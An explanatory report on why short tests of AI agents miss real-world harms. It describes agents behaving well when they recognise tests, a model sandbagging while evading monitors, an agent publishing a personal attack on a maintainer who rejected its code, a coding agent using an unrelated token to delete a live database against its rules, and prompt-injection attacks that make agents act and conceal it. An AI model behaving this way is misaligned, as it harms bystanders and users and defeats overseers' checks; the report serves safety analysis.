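Passing tests is weaker evidence of safety if an agent can recognise when it is being tested. Suppose a developer thinks there is a 10 per cent chance that an agent has a bad habit, which would appear in one relevant task in ten, and the agent then passes 50 relevant tests. An agent with the habit would pass all 50 only about 0.5 per cent of the time, so the developer can lower the estimate to about 0.06 per cent. Now suppose that an agent with the habit would recognise nine tests in ten and behave well in those. It would pass all 50 about 60 per cent of the time, so the estimate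 falls only to about 6 per cent. If it would recognise every test and behave well, the estimate stays at 10 per cent.

Apollo drew a similar conclusion about GPT-6 Astra. It saw low rates of misbehaviour but did not regard them as substantial evidence about the model's alignment in either direction, because the model often showed awareness of being tested and the testing period was short. OpenAI's results from simulated coding tasks partly address this concern. When OpenAI excluded the tasks in which either model's reasoning showed such awareness, GPT-6 Astra still had about 57 per cent fewer serious flags than GPT-5.6 Sol. Awareness expressed in the reasoning therefore does not explain the improvement, but this check cannot rule out awareness that the models did not express.

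### All products face this problem

Aircraft, medicines and cars also face messier conditions in use than in controlled trials, and engineers do not conclude that testing them is futile. This is a fair reply to anyone who thinks the gap between tests and use is peculiar to AI, but making it means accepting all three premises. It also raises the question of whether agents get the same scrutiny. In the Mint article, the chief economic advisor to the Government of India points out that regulators do not certify aircraft after flying them briefly or approve drugs after a two-week trial. He wants long adversarial trials before agents go into hospitals, banks and government, and thinks the burden of proof should lie with those who want to deploy them.

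The comparison is also imperfect. An airline cannot give an aircraft new abilities by ticking a box in a settings menu, and a drug does not work differently because the patient is enrolled in a trial. Vadlamani and colleagues mention an exception in the car industry. Volkswagen's diesel cars ran more cleanly in emissions tests than on the road because engineers had written software to make them do so. A language model can learn to behave differently in tests without anyone intending it. Li and colleagues cite evidence that capabilities training alone led OpenAI's o3 model to begin reasoning about how it would be graded.

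### Capability tests as a ceiling

An agent that cannot write a working exploit before release will not write one afterward, even if its tools and users change. Capability tests could therefore establish the worst harm an agent could do, even if tests of its behaviour are unreliable. This is a good argument about harms that require rare skill, and it is one reason developers test for weapons knowledge separately. It does not affect the first two premises, but it narrows the third to harms within an agent's abilities.

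Agents can still cause many harms without dangerous skills, as when the booking agent brought down a website and the recruitment agent denied people interviews. As models improve, the limits of their abilities also rule out fewer harms, until they rule out very few. OpenAI has classed GPT-6 Astra at its Critical level for cyber capability, which means that with the right tools and access it can find unknown flaws in well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The case for releasing such a model has to rest on how it behaves and on the safeguards around it.

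Tests may also underestimate what a model can do, both because better tools could raise its score and because the model might underperform on purpose. When OpenAI instructed GPT-6 Astra to underperform, the model could avoid detection by the company's monitors. This is not evidence that it held back in its real capability tests, but it makes a low score harder to trust.

### Can ordinary institutions absorb the failures?

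The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor give the broadest reply in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They expect AI to change society over decades, as electricity did, because organisations adopt new technology slowly, especially where mistakes are dangerous. That would leave time for laws, insurers, security teams and professional standards to adapt. They favour resilience, the capacity to limit damage and recover from it, over trying to prevent every failure inside the model.

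Narayanan and Kapoor also hold that safety is not a property of a model alone. A model asked to write a persuasive e-mail cannot detect whether the message is for marketing or for fraud, because that depends on what the sender does with it. Mail filters, browser warnings and bank controls offer better protection. This view supports the argument about testing, because if safety depends on a model's surroundings, a test in one setting cannot establish whether the model is safe in another. Their points do not undermine any of the three premises. They dispute the further step from "tests cannot rule out harm" to "release will do serious damage".

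Whether that step is justified depends largely on speed. In the McKinsey survey, smaller organisations were no more likely to be scaling agents than a year earlier, which is some evidence that adoption is slow. But Stein's count of servers that can execute payments grew more than thirtyfold in little over a year. Speed also matters because institutions need time to intervene once something has gone wrong. The Mint article draws on the sociologist Charles Perrow, who argued that serious accidents are normal in systems whose parts interact in complex ways and quickly pass problems to one another. It gives the example of the 2008 financial crisis, in which regulated firms with compliant products still caused a collapse too fast for anyone to stop.

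Institutions also have to notice a failure before they can absorb it. When a booking site goes down, its engineers notice within minutes and can limit repeated requests that same day. The recruitment agent's one-point gap causes no outage and has no obvious victim, so an employer could use the agent for years before anyone collected the 39,000 cases per group needed to detect the gap.

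## What goes wrong between agents and people?

An agent's user is usually the person best placed to catch its mistakes, since they know what the task was for and can often stop the agent with one keystroke. But users get tired, come to trust the agent, and lose practice at the work they are supposed to check. Some also want the agent to do things they would not do themselves. These changes mostly happen after release. Agents also harm some people who never agreed to deal with them.

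### Ninety-seven approvals in a hundred

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, long asked users for permission before each action by default. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) reports that users approved 97 per cent of these requests. Most commands are routine and deserve approval, so this rate does not prove that users were careless. But the same users rejected 39 per cent of the plans Claude showed them, so they were willing to refuse when they had something worth reading.

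To find out whether people would stop a dangerous command, Anthropic hired 1,053 testers through a research firm to work in a coding environment built for the study. The testers knew they were being evaluated, but not on what. Partway through each session, Anthropic replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command, though approving it did no damage. Only 143 testers, or 13.6 per cent, refused. The refusal rate was about 17 per cent early in a session and about 5 per cent after 50 or more earlier requests. A study with ten requests per session would have recorded a rate close to 17 per cent, and its designers would have thought human approval more than three times as effective as it is late in a long session.

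Anthropic published the experiment to support a change to its product, an "auto mode" in which a classifier checks each action and blocks those that look destructive, irreversible or aimed outside the user's own environment. The classifier stopped 937 of the same 1,053 commands, or 89 per cent. People refused only six of the 116 it let through, so requiring human approval as well would have raised the share stopped by about half a percentage point.

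The testers were not working on their own code and had nothing to lose if it broke, so real users may be more careful. The independent developer Willison (2026) finds the fatigue believable and agrees that auto mode is better than constant prompts. But he notes that it still missed 11 per cent of the commands, and he wants independent confirmation of Anthropic's security claims. He doubts that any version of auto mode could stop an attack in which a software package contains instructions for the agent to fetch some files before running the tests, and the program that fetches them steals the user's data.

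Anthropic also examined real sessions from May and June 2026 that its safety systems had flagged. Of the flagged sessions with manual approval, 6.3 per cent contained serious harm that the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4 per cent of those in auto mode. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own mode and may have used each for different work, and because a model graded the harm.

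Many users had already stopped permission requests from appearing. In June 2026, 49.5 per cent of active command-line users had written a rule that let some shell commands run without approval. Most of these rules were so broad that they allowed almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started in a mode that skips all permission checks. An evaluation that assumes a person will approve each action therefore doesn't test the agent as many customers use it.

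### Trust after 750 sessions

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) used records from Claude Code to follow how supervision changes with experience. People with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in roughly 20 per cent of sessions. By 750 sessions, the share had passed 40 per cent. Over the same period, users began to interrupt the agent more often, from 5 per cent of turns among those with around ten sessions to about 9 per cent among experienced users. (A turn is the stretch of work between the agent starting and stopping.)

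Anthropic concludes that experienced users no longer check every step but watch the agent and step in when something goes wrong. That is plausible, but as Anthropic acknowledges, the same numbers would appear if experienced users took on harder tasks. Not every interruption is a correction. People interrupted to supply missing technical context or corrections in 32 per cent of cases, and because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much in 17 per cent. If those shares also hold for experienced users, they correct the agent in about three turns out of a hundred.

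People also seem to supervise agents less on harder tasks. Among tool calls that Anthropic's customers made through its public API, 87 per cent of those on the simplest tasks showed some human involvement, compared with 67 per cent on highly complex ones. Claude classified the calls, and manual checks found that it sometimes labelled calls as having human involvement when they had none, so the true figures may be lower. Only 0.8 per cent of actions in the sample of 998,481 calls appeared irreversible, such as sending an e-mail to a customer, but that is still about 8,000 actions.

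The agent can make up for some of this. On the most complex tasks, Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often as on the simplest, and it did so more often than people interrupted it. Anthropic warns that the agent may not stop at the right moments.

Users may also be right to trust the agent more and step in less if it is making fewer mistakes. Among Anthropic's own staff, Claude Code's success rate on the hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. But a user's own experience is a small test. By the 3/n rule, a person who has carefully checked 300 bookings and found no errors can rule out only failure rates above 1 per cent, and only for similar bookings.

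A tester hired for an afternoon behaves like a new user. At five sessions a day, a tester would need 150 working days to reach 750 sessions, which is longer than most developers will wait before releasing a model. Anthropic says many of its findings could not have come from pre-deployment testing alone, because the model, the user and the product together determine how much autonomy an agent has.

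### Reading the plan instead of the work

Usage records count clicks but don't show what people look at before they click. Dhanorkar, Passi and Vorvoreanu (2026), in *Human oversight of agentic systems in practice*, asked 17 experienced software developers how they supervise their coding agents. The developers did much of this work before the agent started a task, by setting limits on what it could touch, breaking large jobs into small ones, and drafting plans with it. They reviewed the result afterwards but rarely watched the agent while it worked, and most never looked at its reasoning on their own initiative.

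That seems to conflict with Anthropic's account of experienced users who monitor and intervene, but both may be true. The developers mostly gave their agents small tasks that finished quickly, so there was little to watch. They also noticed trouble through rough signs, such as an agent running for an unusually long time, and a user can interrupt an agent for that reason without having followed its work.

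When reviewing finished work, the developers relied on four shortcuts:

- They treated the agent's plan as a faithful account of what it had done.
- They took passing tests as proof that the code was correct.
- They skimmed the code, the agent's explanations and its summaries of changes.
- They trusted the agent in areas they did not know.

Each shortcut saves time but depends on an assumption. Checking the plan is enough if the agent followed it. The high rejection rate for plans in Claude Code suggests that people take this shortcut, putting their effort into the plan and then approving the individual steps with little scrutiny. Passing tests are reassuring if the tests are good, but the agent may have written the tests as well as the code. Skimming a summary works only if the summary mentions the problems, and the reports from OpenAI's GPT-6.2 models did not always do so.

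The fourth shortcut is the hardest to avoid. One developer had shipped a feature in Go, a programming language he had not known a month earlier. He had reviewed every line, and they "looked legit". Another ran the same prompt through two agents and felt more confident when they agreed, but agreement helps only if they do not tend to make the same mistakes.

Dhanorkar and colleagues see these habits as necessary adaptations rather than laziness, because nobody can read everything an agent produces. One reason is that people understand code less well when they did not write it. A developer who wanted to change a font size spent "quite a bit of time" working out where to do it. Another is that any correction may alter other parts of the program, so a careful reviewer has to start again after each one.

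The interviews took place in July and August 2025, and 12 of the 17 participants worked for the same large technology company as the researchers. The study cannot show how common each shortcut is. The participants knew their tools well and had good reason to check them, so less expert users probably check less. A short usability test may miss these shortcuts, because a paid tester with one output to review and no deadline has little need for them.

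### Losing the skill to check

Skill takes longer to rebuild than attention, which can recover after a break. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) that supervising agents weakens the abilities that supervision requires. Someone who judges an agent's actions as they happen needs to know the subject, follow what the agent is doing and think critically about it. People keep these abilities by doing the work that the agent now does.

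The argument extends an older one about industrial control rooms and aircraft. In 1983 the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described the "irony of automation", in which a reliable machine leaves its operator little to do except take over when it fails, which is when the operator most needs practice. Similarly, when an agent makes a mistake, an accountant who has let it reconcile the books for two years will have to find the error with little recent practice.

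Mitchell and colleagues also describe a possible feedback loop. Developers use people's approvals and ratings to train models and judge agents' performance. If tired users approve whatever reads smoothly, training may reward confident summaries and plans that are easy to skim. Later users are then less likely to look closely, which makes their approvals an even worse guide to whether the work was right.

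The evidence for this argument is uneven. Anthropic's experiment supports the claim about fatigue, at least within a session. The paper's evidence for the loss of skill comes from research into earlier automation, studies of other AI tools, users' own reports, and early brain measurements of people who wrote essays with a language model. None of this measures how much worse a person becomes at supervising an agent after a year of doing so. The feedback loop is a hypothesis about what training could do, and the paper calls it "potential".

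The authors doubt that people will learn how far to trust agents as they did with search engines, because a search engine returns pages for the user to judge, while an agent asks the user to authorise actions in a plan that is already running. They agree that better explanations and logs would help, but not that these would solve the problem, since explanations can be wrong, can increase unwarranted trust, and still need a reader who is alert enough to use them. They also reject the claim that better-aligned models will make supervision unnecessary, partly because a flexible agent serves people whose wishes conflict, so some failures are unavoidable.

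Their remedies include having users write down their own view before seeing the agent's, regular practice without AI, enforced breaks, and rotating people between tasks. They also suggest planting known errors, called "canaries", in an agent's output to check whether the reviewer notices them. Anthropic's dangerous command was a canary, and an employer could run a similar test every month rather than once. But users may dislike tools that make them think harder, and measuring how carefully employees review work is a form of workplace surveillance.

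Auto mode and these remedies would both spare people a stream of trivial requests. But auto mode does this by having a classifier handle nearly all the decisions, which removes most of users' chances to practise making them. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves, and users of auto mode would have less practice when they do.

Harms that build up over repeated interaction, such as over-reliance and manipulation, are easy to miss because no single answer or action causes them. *Towards interactive evaluations for interaction harms in human-AI systems* (Ibrahim et al., 2025) argues that tests of isolated outputs fail to capture these harms. Testing also ends before testers have had time to lose skills by relying on an agent. To measure that loss, researchers would have to follow the same workers for months and compare them with similar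 people who had worked without an agent.

### More than 8,000 imagined accidents

Studies of supervision deal mostly with programmers, who can at least run their code to see whether it works. *Unaccountable Delegation, Fading Skills* used a language model to imagine risks in other jobs. The researchers took 2,078 computer-based tasks from a United States government database of occupations, covering 209 jobs from acute care nurse to manager. They gave each task to GPT-4o mini with a description of how agents, goals, surroundings and workers interact, and asked for up to five risks, which produced 8,356 scenarios. To build their taxonomy, they added 222 workplace incidents from three public databases and 11 failures from the *Agents of Chaos* red-teaming exercise.

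Erroneous actions are the largest of the taxonomy's 15 categories, with 30.6 per cent of the generated scenarios. In these, the agent usually misreads data or a situation, or gives bad advice based on that misreading. Fabrication accounts for only 0.7 per cent of all scenarios. The erosion of workers' abilities is the second-largest category, with 21.3 per cent, and most of its scenarios involve people who stop questioning or checking the agent's output.

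Keeping a person involved did not remove these risks. The agent was assisting a worker rather than replacing one in 69.5 per cent of the erroneous actions and 97 per cent of the scenarios about lost ability. Full automation produced more financial losses and operational failures for the organisation.

The researchers conclude that most risks arise from how agents and people work together, but this depends on how the scenarios are counted. The two largest categories support the conclusion, since together they make up 51.9 per cent of the scenarios. The researchers also label each scenario by where the risk arises. Adding up those labels across all categories puts human interaction first at about 47 per cent, just short of a majority, followed by the agent's technical capability at 37 per cent and wider systemic effects at 16 per cent.

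These percentages describe what one model wrote when researchers asked it to consider each kind of risk, and don't estimate how often anything happens at work. Another model or prompt might have produced a different mix. Forty-five workers rated scenarios from their own jobs at an average of 4.03 out of 5 for plausibility, but a plausible accident may still be rare. The scenarios are more useful as a list of things to look for than as a measure of frequency. Skill loss, for example, seldom appears in incident databases because it doesn't happen on a specific date, and 79 per cent of the scenarios about it are labelled "limited" in severity. A short test would miss it because such tests check for serious failures that happen on a particular day.

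### Asking a machine to cheat

Supervision also assumes that the user wants the agent to behave honestly. Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues (2025), in *Delegation to artificial intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour*, tested what people ask for when a machine acts for them. They used a standard experiment in which participants privately observe a die roll, report the number, and are paid that number in cents. Over ten rolls, an honest participant would earn about 35 cents, and one who always reported a six would earn 60.

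In the first study, the researchers randomly assigned 597 people to report the rolls themselves or to instruct a machine in one of three ways.

| Method | What the participant did | Share who were honest |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No machine | Reported each roll personally | 95% |
| Rules | Told the machine what to report for each possible roll | About 75% |
| Training examples | Picked one of three sets of past reports: honest, partly dishonest, or all sixes | About 50% |
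| Goal | Set a dial between "maximize accuracy" and "maximize profit" | About 15% |

Honesty fell as the instructions became vaguer. To cheat with rules, participants had to write that a roll of two should be reported as a six, but with the dial they only had to turn it towards profit. Köbis and colleagues think this makes cheating morally easier, because people can profit from a lie without having to state it. In a second study of 801 people, those in the delegation groups could choose whether to use the machine. About half did, and their honesty rates were almost the same.

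The 15 per cent figure depends on a strict definition. Anyone who set the dial even one notch away from full accuracy counted as at least a partial cheat, though some of them may not have thought they were cheating. The overall result also held when the researchers analysed the size of the reported rolls instead.

A third study used ordinary language, which is closer to how people instruct today's agents. The researchers asked 390 people to write instructions for a human agent and for a machine. About a quarter of the instructions asked for some cheating, by the writers' own description, and there was no clear evidence that people requested more cheating from machines than from humans. The Max Planck Institute for Human Development's *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behavior* reports that human agents complied with 42 per cent of requests for full cheating, although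 they could earn a bonus for doing so, while GPT-4 complied with 93 per cent. In a game about declaring income for tax, the rates were 26 per cent for humans and 61 per cent for GPT-4.

Suppose that a million people delegate a task like this and 15 per cent ask for full cheating, roughly the share in the third study. Human agents complying at the experiment's rate would carry out about 63,000 of those requests, and machines about 140,000. The difference arises because the clerk or assistant who would have refused is gone, even though the people making the requests are no less honest. This harms those on the other side of the transaction, such as other taxpayers. The number of requests may also rise if software lets people set a goal rather than tell a lie.

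These examples are illustrations rather than forecasts. The participants were playing for cents, and real tax fraud carries penalties. The models in the study (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Llama 3.3 and Claude 3.5 Sonnet) are also several generations old, and newer ones may refuse more often. The researchers tested various safeguards. General appeals to ethics had little effect, and the most effective safeguard was a message in the user's prompt that explicitly forbade cheating on the specific task. A developer cannot write such a message for every task customers might delegate, and a customer who wants to cheat will not add one.

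Köbis and colleagues revealed this risk in a short experiment that let paid participants profit from cheating and choose their own instructions. Short tests therefore don't always miss such risks. A typical safety benchmark supplies the request, so it doesn't measure what customers will ask for. A tester would also have little reason to flag an instruction such as "maximise profit", which breaks no rule by itself.

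### People who never chose the agent

In February 2026 Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer maintainer of Matplotlib, turned down a code change from an AI agent called MJ Rathbun. Matplotlib, a widely used Python library for drawing charts, required a human to be involved in contributions. The agent, which had looked into Shambaugh's past work on the project, then published a blog post attacking him by name. It accused him of gatekeeping and prejudice and speculated that he felt threatened. The agent later posted an apology.

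Shambaugh described the case on his blog. At first nobody knew who ran the agent. Someone later contacted him anonymously, claiming to be its operator. They described the agent as an experiment in contributing to scientific software, and said they had supervised it very little and had not ordered the post or read it before it went up. They also shared the file that set the agent's personality, which contained instructions to hold strong opinions and not to back down.

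The operator's role remains uncertain because the account comes from one unidentified person with an obvious reason to play it down, and a published post looks the same whether an agent wrote it unprompted or a person asked for it. If the account is true, the operator set a combative tone and then stopped watching, and the agent chose the target and the method. If it is false, the operator used the agent as cover for a personal attack. Either way, Shambaugh had no part in setting up the agent and no named owner to complain to.

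Paid testers would probably have missed this because they play the part of users. They can report whether the agent did what they wanted, but the agent harmed someone else it dealt with during the task. To find the problem, a developer would have to include a maintainer who rejects the agent's work, give the agent somewhere to publish, and let it continue after the coding task had failed. Many coding tests would end at the rejection and record only that the agent had not completed the task.

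Agents can also influence people who know they are talking to one. *AI systems out-persuade expert humans* (Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026), a preprint from the UK AI Security Institute and the University of Oxford, reports that AI systems were more persuasive than champion debaters and nearly three times as effective as professional canvassers at getting people to donate real money.

Developers can measure persuasive skill before release, as this research did, but they cannot know in advance who will use it, for what cause, or how many times an agent will return to the same person. Unlike a canvasser, who moves on after a refusal, an agent with a memory and an e-mail account can write again the next week with a different argument.

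## What goes wrong between agents and the systems they act on?

Much of what an agent reads comes from strangers, in web pages, incoming e-mails and comments in shared code. If a stranger hides an instruction in that text, the agent may carry it out using its user's accounts and money. Even without an attacker, an agent can delete the wrong database, or complete its task by using up server capacity and volunteers' time that other people need.

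### Why a model takes data for commands

In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of recruitment software that asks a language model to score each CV. A candidate can hide a line in their CV telling the model to approve it for interview. The developers intended the CV to be read as data, but the model may follow the line as an instruction.

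Databases have a similar weakness. In an SQL injection attack, someone types a database command into a field on a web page, such as the surname box, and the database runs it. Programmers can prevent this with parameterised queries, which keep the command apart from the visitor's text, so the database never runs the text. A language model has no separate channel for data. The harness joins the developer's rules, the user's request and the contents of a web page into one sequence, and the model predicts what comes next.

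Harnesses label each part of a model's input to distinguish the user's words from a tool's output. Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, tested whether models rely on these labels. They took ordinary passages from the web and gave each one five labels in turn: system instructions, user, the model's own reasoning, its answer to the user, and tool output. They then trained a simple classifier to predict the label from the model's internal activity. Because the passages were the same under every label, the classifier could learn only how the labels changed that activity.

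Next, they applied the classifier to a conversation about gardening. With the correct labels, it assigned the passages of model reasoning an average 85 per cent probability of being reasoning. The figure was 83 per cent when the researchers removed the labels and 85 per cent when they labelled the whole conversation as the user's words. The model's internal representation of who was speaking depended on how the text sounded and almost not at all on the label. The model can therefore mistake a line on a web page for the user's words if it reads like something a user would write.

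This confusion also predicted which attacks would work. Across 1,000 attempts to make agents leak private data, the success rate rose from 2 per cent where the classifier measured the least confusion to 70 per cent where it measured the most. Outsiders cannot use this method on closed commercial models because it requires access to a model's internal activity, so the finding may not hold for all of them.

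Developers can mark outside text more clearly and train models to give less weight to instructions inside it. *A Lifecycle and Application-Stack Survey of Large Language Model Vulnerabilities* (2026) calls such labels useful engineering but not a hard security boundary. David C doubts that developers will ever fix prompt injection as completely as they can fix SQL injection. He compares it to the "confused deputy" problem, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged program into acting for them. Programmers can fix an ordinary confused deputy, but he considers language models "inherently confusable".

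### What the success rates measure

Published success rates for prompt injection range from zero to nearly 100 per cent, largely because the tests use different models, attackers and numbers of attempts. Ye and colleagues cite studies in which human red-teamers and attacks that adapt to the model had success rates close to 100 per cent, even against models with near-perfect benchmark scores.

*How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a public competition in which 464 people made about 272,000 attempts to attack 13 models. In each of 41 scenarios, an agent worked for a user, and the participant controlled one piece of text that the agent would read, such as an e-mail or a file. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent took a specified harmful action and left any sign of it out of its closing message.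 In one scenario, the participant used a marketing e-mail to try to make the agent mark a message about a contract deadline as read and leave it out of the user's summary.

Every model was vulnerable to attack, with success rates ranging from 0.5 per cent of attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 per cent against Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants found a working attack against Gemini in all 37 scenarios in the final results, and against Opus in 13. Successes rose roughly in line with attempts throughout, so participants do not seem to have run out of attacks.

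Dziemian and colleagues regard these rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants saw the whole conversation before writing their text and knew which action to aim for. A real attacker would have to find this out. But the rates average over good and bad attempts, and a real attacker can reuse the best one. The 44 attacks that had worked on Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 per cent of the time against the other models. An attacker can also put the same text where thousands of agents will read it, such as on a web page or in a malicious tool that spreads through a shared marketplace. If 10,000 agents read it and 0.5 per cent follow it, the attack affects 50 users.

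Some newer models resist attacks better. In July 2026 Anthropic published results on a follow-up benchmark with 28 new scenarios and 1,130 attacks chosen because they carried over well from one model to another. The table shows how often an attacker succeeded.

| Model | One attempt | Within 15 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.2% | 2.0% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0.5% | 5.5% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.1% | 20.0% |

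If the 15 attempts were independent and each had a 3.1 per cent chance of success, the chance of at least one success would be about 38 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol (1 − 0.969¹⁵), almost twice the measured figure. Attempts probably succeed often in some scenarios and rarely in others. An average rate doesn't show this variation, which matters because an attacker needs to find only one vulnerable scenario.

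The comparison comes from Anthropic, which made the winning model, but Anthropic tested its own models without extra safeguards, while competitors' public versions may have had some. The choice of attacks also matters, since GPT-5.6 Sol's attack success rate within 15 attempts was 27.0 per cent in Gray Swan's test for OpenAI.

Resistance to prompt injection also depends on where the agent works. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 resisted injections typed directly into a chat better than those that arrived through tools and outside content, the usual route for injections against agents. According to VentureBeat, Claude Opus 4.6 withstood all 200 injection attempts in a restricted coding environment in tests published in February 2026. When it operated a graphical interface, single attempts succeeded 17.8 per cent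 of the time. By the 200th attempt the rate was 78.6 per cent, or 57.1 per cent with safeguards.

Attacks succeed more often when the attacker is stronger. OpenAI trained a model called GPT-Red to find prompt injections and ran it against GPT-5.1 in a replica of the competition. GPT-Red succeeded in 84 per cent of scenarios, compared with 13 per cent for human red-teamers.

The most optimistic result concerns browsers. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reports that attacks on Opus 5 failed in all 129 browser scenarios in Anthropic's own tests. That is a large improvement if it holds. But by the 3/n rule, 129 scenarios without a successful attack are compatible with a failure rate of up to 2.3 per cent, and that bound applies only to attackers like those in the test.

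### Nine seconds at PocketOS

An agent with broad permissions can do as much damage by mistake as an attacker could on purpose. On 24 April 2026, the date given by the AI Incident Database, a coding agent deleted the live database of PocketOS, a small company whose software car-rental firms use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, a coding tool, running Claude Opus 4.6. Crane, in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, gives the view of PocketOS's founder. Abdelwahab, in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, gives that of Railway, the company that hosted the database. Together they describe this sequence:

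1. The agent was working in PocketOS's staging environment, a separate copy of the system for trying out changes, when it ran into a credential that did not match.
2. It set out to fix the problem by deleting a storage volume, which nobody had asked it to do.
3. It looked for a way to do so and found an access token in a file unrelated to the task.
4. It sent Railway one command to delete the volume, which held the live data.
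5. Railway's system accepted the token and deleted the volume at once.

Crane says the deletion took nine seconds. Railway's programming interface (API), which other software uses to send it commands, did not require confirmation. A valid token shows that someone once granted access, but not that the owner wants a particular deletion.

The two accounts differ on how much protection was available.

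| Question | The owner's account | The supplier's account |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Could the token have been narrower? | No. PocketOS created it to manage web domains, and nothing warned that it could also delete data | Yes. Narrower tokens existed, but Railway had not made the choice obvious |
| Did backups survive? | No. They were on the same volume, and the latest usable copy was three months old | Yes. Railway also kept copies off-site, but the deletion made backups look unavailable |
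| Could anyone undo the deletion? | Railway could not say, even after 30 hours | The dashboard allowed 48 hours to undo a deletion, but the API did not |

Crane wrote his account before Railway restored the data. Railway had done so by 27 April, apparently in full, according to Tom's Hardware's *Victim of AI agent that deleted company's entire database gets their data* (2026). This supports Railway's account of the backups. The two sides disagree less about tokens than it appears, because Abdelwahab concedes that the easiest way to create a token gave it more access than the work required. The option of a narrower token does not help a customer who does not know that the current one is broad.

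Both writers had interests to protect. Crane had contacted lawyers and blamed Cursor and Railway, but his own company had left the token where an agent could find it and had no recent copy of its data elsewhere. Railway wants customers to use its agent tools, and Abdelwahab writes that an agent cannot go rogue with them because their actions are predefined. That claim is too strong, because an agent can still choose the wrong predefined action. Tom's Hardware had seen no statement from Cursor or Anthropic, whose software initiated the deletion.

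Crane also asked the agent to explain itself, and it listed the rules it had broken and wrote that it had guessed. This explanation is weak evidence of what went wrong, because a model can generate a plausible explanation afterwards without any record of what caused its earlier output. By Crane's account, the agent ran a destructive command despite written rules against doing so, which is more telling. The Indian Express reports that other agents also took unauthorised actions in 2026, during cybersecurity evaluations.

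The recovery did not undo all the harm. On the Saturday after the deletion, customers arrived to collect their cars and the rental firms had no record of them. Crane spent the day helping the firms rebuild bookings from payment records, calendars and e-mails. These firms and their customers had not chosen Cursor, and many had probably never heard of Railway.

### Twenty more submissions a week

An agent can also cause harm by doing its task correctly, if the task uses up something that others share. Suppose two volunteers maintain an open-source library and together have ten hours a week to review proposed changes. Each review takes half an hour and 20 changes arrive each week, so they just keep up. Then agents start sending another 20 a week. After ten weeks, 200 changes are waiting, and anyone who submits a new one will wait ten weeks for an answer.

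The queue of changes awaiting review grows even if every change is correct, because someone still has to read each one. Until recently, the effort of writing changes limited how many changes people submitted. Agents remove much of that limit, but reviewers have no more time than before. Each user sees only that their own agent has finished its job.

Projects can protect reviewers by requiring a human to be involved in contributions, as Matplotlib does. But a newcomer who writes code with an agent's help may then have to prove their own part in it, and the project will turn away some good fixes. Enforcing the rule can also provoke a dispute, as it did for Scott Shambaugh. His case alone isn't enough to estimate how much of maintainers' time agents take up. Project records show which changes maintainers closed but not how long they spent reading them, and they don't always indicate whether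 an agent wrote them.

Websites face the same problem with server capacity. A person looking for a hotel might open five pages, while an agent can open 500 to save its user ten euros. Sites can block agents only if they can recognise them, and some agents imitate ordinary browser traffic. Suppose a site gets a million visits a day from people and 100,000 from agents. A filter that catches 90 per cent of agent visits and wrongly blocks 1 per cent of human visits will block 90,000 agent visits and 10,000 human ones. It will also shut out people who rely on an agent because they find the site hard to use, such as someone who cannot operate a mouse.

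Requiring a log-in lets a site limit each account instead, but it ends anonymous reading and adds a step for everyone. The English Wikipedia lets people edit most articles without an account, and a log-in rule aimed at agents would also discourage readers who stop to correct a date.

Agents can also harm a shared resource that is less visible than a queue or a server, such as security. ITPro's *Five Eyes agencies sound alarm over risky agentic AI deployments* reports a warning from the cybersecurity centres of Australia, Canada, New Zealand, the UK and the US. In one of their examples, an agent meant to maximise uptime might disable security updates to avoid restarts. This would improve the agent's score but make everyone who depends on the system easier to attack.

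### Why a frozen test misses these failures

Developers keep test environments fixed so that they can compare successive models, but attackers tailor their attacks to current agents. Anthropic stopped reporting one prompt injection benchmark because its models had scored at or near the maximum for several releases, and it warns that fixed sets of known attacks can give a false sense of security. OpenAI dropped a test called "Connectors" for a similar reason. A comparison by VentureBeat found that Connectors had been the only kind of injection test in the GPT-5.5 system card, and that Google had published no injection results for its Gemini 3 models.

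Ye and colleagues point out that a model can get the same high score on a fixed test for two different reasons. It may treat web pages only as data, in which case it should also resist unfamiliar attacks. Or it may have learned the wording of familiar attacks, which helps little against new ones.

Real systems also change. Railway added the 48-hour undo to its API within days of the PocketOS deletion. Before then, a test modeled on the dashboard would have treated deletions as recoverable, even though customers could not undo those made through the API. A test modeled on the old API would now be wrong too, because it would assume that customers still cannot undo them. Railway's chief executive first replied to Crane that such a deletion should not be possible and added, "We have evals for this." To catch this failure, a tester would have had to leave a powerful token in an unrelated file,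 give the agent a small problem that it could try to solve by deleting something, and connect it to an API without an undo. Each of these conditions is easy to set up, but few people would think of combining them beforehand.

Sandbox tests miss harm to shared resources for a simpler reason. A mock code repository can accept the hundredth submission as easily as the first, and the tester resets it after each run. The test records whether the change worked, but it includes no volunteer who loses half an hour reviewing a submission or quits after a year of growing queues.

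### Permissions, backups and confirmation

Ordinary precautions would have prevented most of the damage at PocketOS. A token restricted to the staging environment could not have deleted live data, and an undo option would have restored the data the same day. Off-site copies did eventually restore it. ITPro reports that the agencies advise putting "resilience, reversibility and risk containment" ahead of efficiency. This approach still works when the model makes a mistake.

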